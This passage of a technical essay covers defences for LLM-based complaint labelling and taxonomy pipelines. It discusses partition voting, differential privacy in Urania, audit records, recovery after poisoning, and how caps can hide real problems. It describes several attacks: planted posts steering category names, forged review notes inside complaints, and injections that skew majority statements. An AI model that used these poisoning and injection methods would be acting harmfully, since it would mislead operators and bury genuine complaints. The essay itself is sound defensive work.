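When a general-purpose LLM labels posts without training on them, the operator can still partition the stored examples in its prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) uses a similar method for question answering. Software divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers. A few corrupted passages can then affect only a few answers. For a labelling step, the operator would pay for several model calls per post instead of one.

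This protects a post from other people's planted examples, but not from its own text. If a complaint contains a forged review note, every voter reads that note.

Names are harder to vote on than labels. One group may propose "late parcels" and another "slow delivery", so software has to decide whether they mean the same thing. Generated text is also harder to certify, because changing one word changes the probabilities of every word after it, so separate guarantees for each word don't hold for the whole phrase. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition voting to cover phrases when training data is poisoned. In practical backdoor tests, this kind of voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. It takes a lot of computation, because many models have to produce every answer.

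An operator can also train a model to count opinions before it writes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) did this for statements meant to reflect a group's majority view. The model listed each participant's stance, worked out the majority, and then wrote the statement. This defence corrected more than 70% of the cases in which an injection had pushed the statement away from the majority. A naming model could count what the sampled complaints are about, but this wouldn't guarantee an accurate name, and planted posts would still determine the name if they made up most of the sample.

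### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect people's secrets, but it also limits what one record can change. Take two collections that differ by a single record. For any possible result, a differentially private system must satisfy

P(result with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it) + δ,

and the same with the two collections swapped. Here ε sets the strength of the limit, with smaller values being stricter, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Software meets the condition by adding random noise.

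The bound weakens quickly as the number of planted records grows. Leaving δ aside, *k* records can multiply a probability by up to *e*^(*k*ε). Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a total ε of at most 0.04 for Google's published statistics. If the same limit applied to a list of categories, and a false category had a 1% chance of appearing without any planted posts, one planted post could raise that chance to at most 1.04%. Fifty could raise it to at most 7.4%, and 100 to at most 55%. An actual attack might achieve much less.

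Nor does the noise remove planted posts from a count. A hundred invented complaints still raise the published number by 100 on average.

Google's study used Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a private counterpart to Clio. Urania groups chats around noisy cluster centres, adds noise to each cluster's size, and drops clusters whose noisy size is below a minimum. For each sampled chat, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software adds noise to the keyword totals, and another model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone.

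That last step may protect a taxonomy better than the noise does. The model that writes the description never reads the chats or summaries of them, so a command in a planted chat can't reach it. The attacker can still influence which keywords are selected. If the software sampled all 600 posts in the enlarged category, 100 planted ones could add 100 votes to each of five keywords. The noise typically changes a total by only about seven votes at the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested.

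Formal guarantees cause some topics to be lost. To measure this loss, Liu and colleagues checked how many topics from a version of Clio without formal guarantees also appeared in Urania's results. The table gives the total ε across all the steps.

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Between the second row and the last, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. A model acting as judge still preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because the keywords kept them focused. Even an ε of 5 allows one record to multiply a probability by up to 148, so the formal bound rules out little manipulation at any of these settings. Google's study used a much lower ε, which suggests that very large collections can tolerate stricter limits, although the two studies measured different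 things.

Annamalai and colleagues ran the closest thing to an attack test, using CLIOPATRA on a simplified Urania. When the attacker named a disease, it was right every time on Clio. On Urania, it was right 15% to 51% of the time at an ε of 25 and 58% to 100% at an ε of 50, depending on the model. Some of this drop came from noise putting an unrelated disease in the description, which protects a patient's privacy but would be an error in a taxonomy. Urania can also publish a cluster that contains no chats, with random keywords, if noise raises its count above the minimum.

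Urania's guarantee also applies per conversation, not per user. An attacker with 100 chats from one account is therefore limited only by the weaker bound for 100 records, unless the operator caps the number of chats per user.

### What to record before anything goes wrong

None of these limits stops every attack, so the operator also needs to be able to undo one. This takes records that the pipeline has to keep from the start. For each label, they should include:

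- the post exactly as the model received it, with its author and time
- the versions of the prompt, the model and the taxonomy
- any stored examples that software added to the prompt
- the model's answer, and any correction by a person

For each category, the operator needs a record of the posts or summaries that the naming model read, the proposals behind each change to the definition, and who approved each change. The operator should also regularly save a complete copy of the carried-over state, and mark a copy as trusted only after an audit. Several old copies should be kept because a slow attack may have begun before the latest one was saved.

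Keeping these records weakens users' privacy. Clio was designed to let staff learn about usage without reading conversations, whereas a full history lets someone trace a category back to named users. An operator can restrict who opens the history and delete it after a set period, but it can't rerun the pipeline on deleted posts.

### Why deleting the planted posts is not enough

If 100 planted posts lead the pipeline to create a category and it later assigns 100 genuine posts to that category, deleting the planted posts leaves only genuine posts under the attacker's chosen name, which makes the category look more legitimate than before.

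| What the planted posts changed | What remains after deletion | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic names and definitions | The wording in later prompts | Restore the trusted taxonomy |
| Stored examples | Genuine posts wrongly labelled by copying | Restore the old examples and relabel |
| Cluster centres | The shifted boundary | Recompute from trusted posts |
| A classifier trained on the labels | The learned weights | Retrain on corrected labels |
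| Published counts | The old charts and decisions based on them | Publish a correction |

The operator can begin recovery before being sure of an attack. The operator first quarantines the suspect category, keeping its posts but preventing its name, examples and labels from influencing later runs. The operator then restores the last trusted state, removes the suspected posts, and reruns the pipeline on everything else that has arrived since that state.

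If nobody is sure which posts were planted, the operator can rerun the pipeline for that period twice, once with the suspected posts and once without them. If a category appears in both runs, other posts support it. A category that disappears without the suspected posts depended on them, but it could still be a small genuine category if some of the removed posts were honest.

If an attack lasted six weeks, rerunning the about 60,000 genuine posts from that period would cost roughly $29 at the rate estimated in the Clio paper. Checking the results by hand would cost far more. Rerunning one trusted week as well shows how much of any difference between the old and new results comes from the model rather than the attack.

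Partition voting makes this repair easier. If the operator assigned posts to parts by author, removing five accounts requires retraining at most five of the small classifiers.

### When a limit hides a real problem

The main objection to caps and delays is that they can suppress the complaints an operator most needs to see. Suppose 30 customers a week report that a charger overheats, and a new category requires 50 authors within a week. The real fault never gets a category, while an attacker with 60 accounts gets one immediately. Counting authors over several weeks would give the real fault a category in the second week, but even that delay could be dangerous if the charger can start a fire.

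Requiring a minimum number of authors for each category may exclude small groups. If the minimum is 50, twenty blind customers who can't use a new checkout page could complain every week without their problem becoming a category. Removing near-duplicates can also undercount a legitimate campaign, so that 300 members of a consumer group who send the same letter count as one complaint.

Methods with formal guarantees have the same weakness. Annamalai and colleagues note that the loss of quality under differential privacy often falls disproportionately on outliers and underrepresented groups. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, describe a private method for building taxonomies in which a proposed category survives only if its noisy count exceeds

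1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where σ is the amount of noise, δ is the permitted chance that a category with a single record gets through, and Φ⁻¹ converts that chance into a number of standard deviations. With a σ of 10 and a δ of 0.00001, the threshold is about 44. A planted batch of 100 would almost always pass, while a genuine topic with 30 posts would pass about 9% of the time.

To recover rare topics, Chen and colleagues have a model suggest further categories from its general knowledge. This could restore a rare but familiar complaint, such as a missing manual, but is much less likely to help with a fault nobody has seen before.

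A better compromise is to let a few posts trigger a review but require more before the taxonomy changes. Software could immediately send any small, unusual group of complaints to a person, putting possible injuries at the front of the queue. It would keep the posts together under a provisional heading that it leaves out of later prompts. An attacker could still waste reviewers' time with invented injuries, but that may be better than missing real ones.

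### Review and appeals

How much checking a label needs depends on how it will be used. A mistaken label on an internal chart does little harm and is easy to correct. Before an operator recalls a product, refuses a refund or closes an account, a person should read the original posts and look for evidence outside them, such as delivery records or a test of the product.

People should also be able to appeal labels that affect them. The reviewer needs the full post and the record of how the pipeline handled it, and shouldn't simply ask the same model again. An author may be innocent even if the post contains an injection, as the mistaken rejection of a NeurIPS paper showed.

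Appeals won't reveal every mistake, because most authors never learn that a cap excluded their post or that software treated it as a duplicate. The operator can estimate how common these mistakes are by having people read a random sample of the posts that the limits removed. If most of the sample are honest complaints, the limits are too strict.
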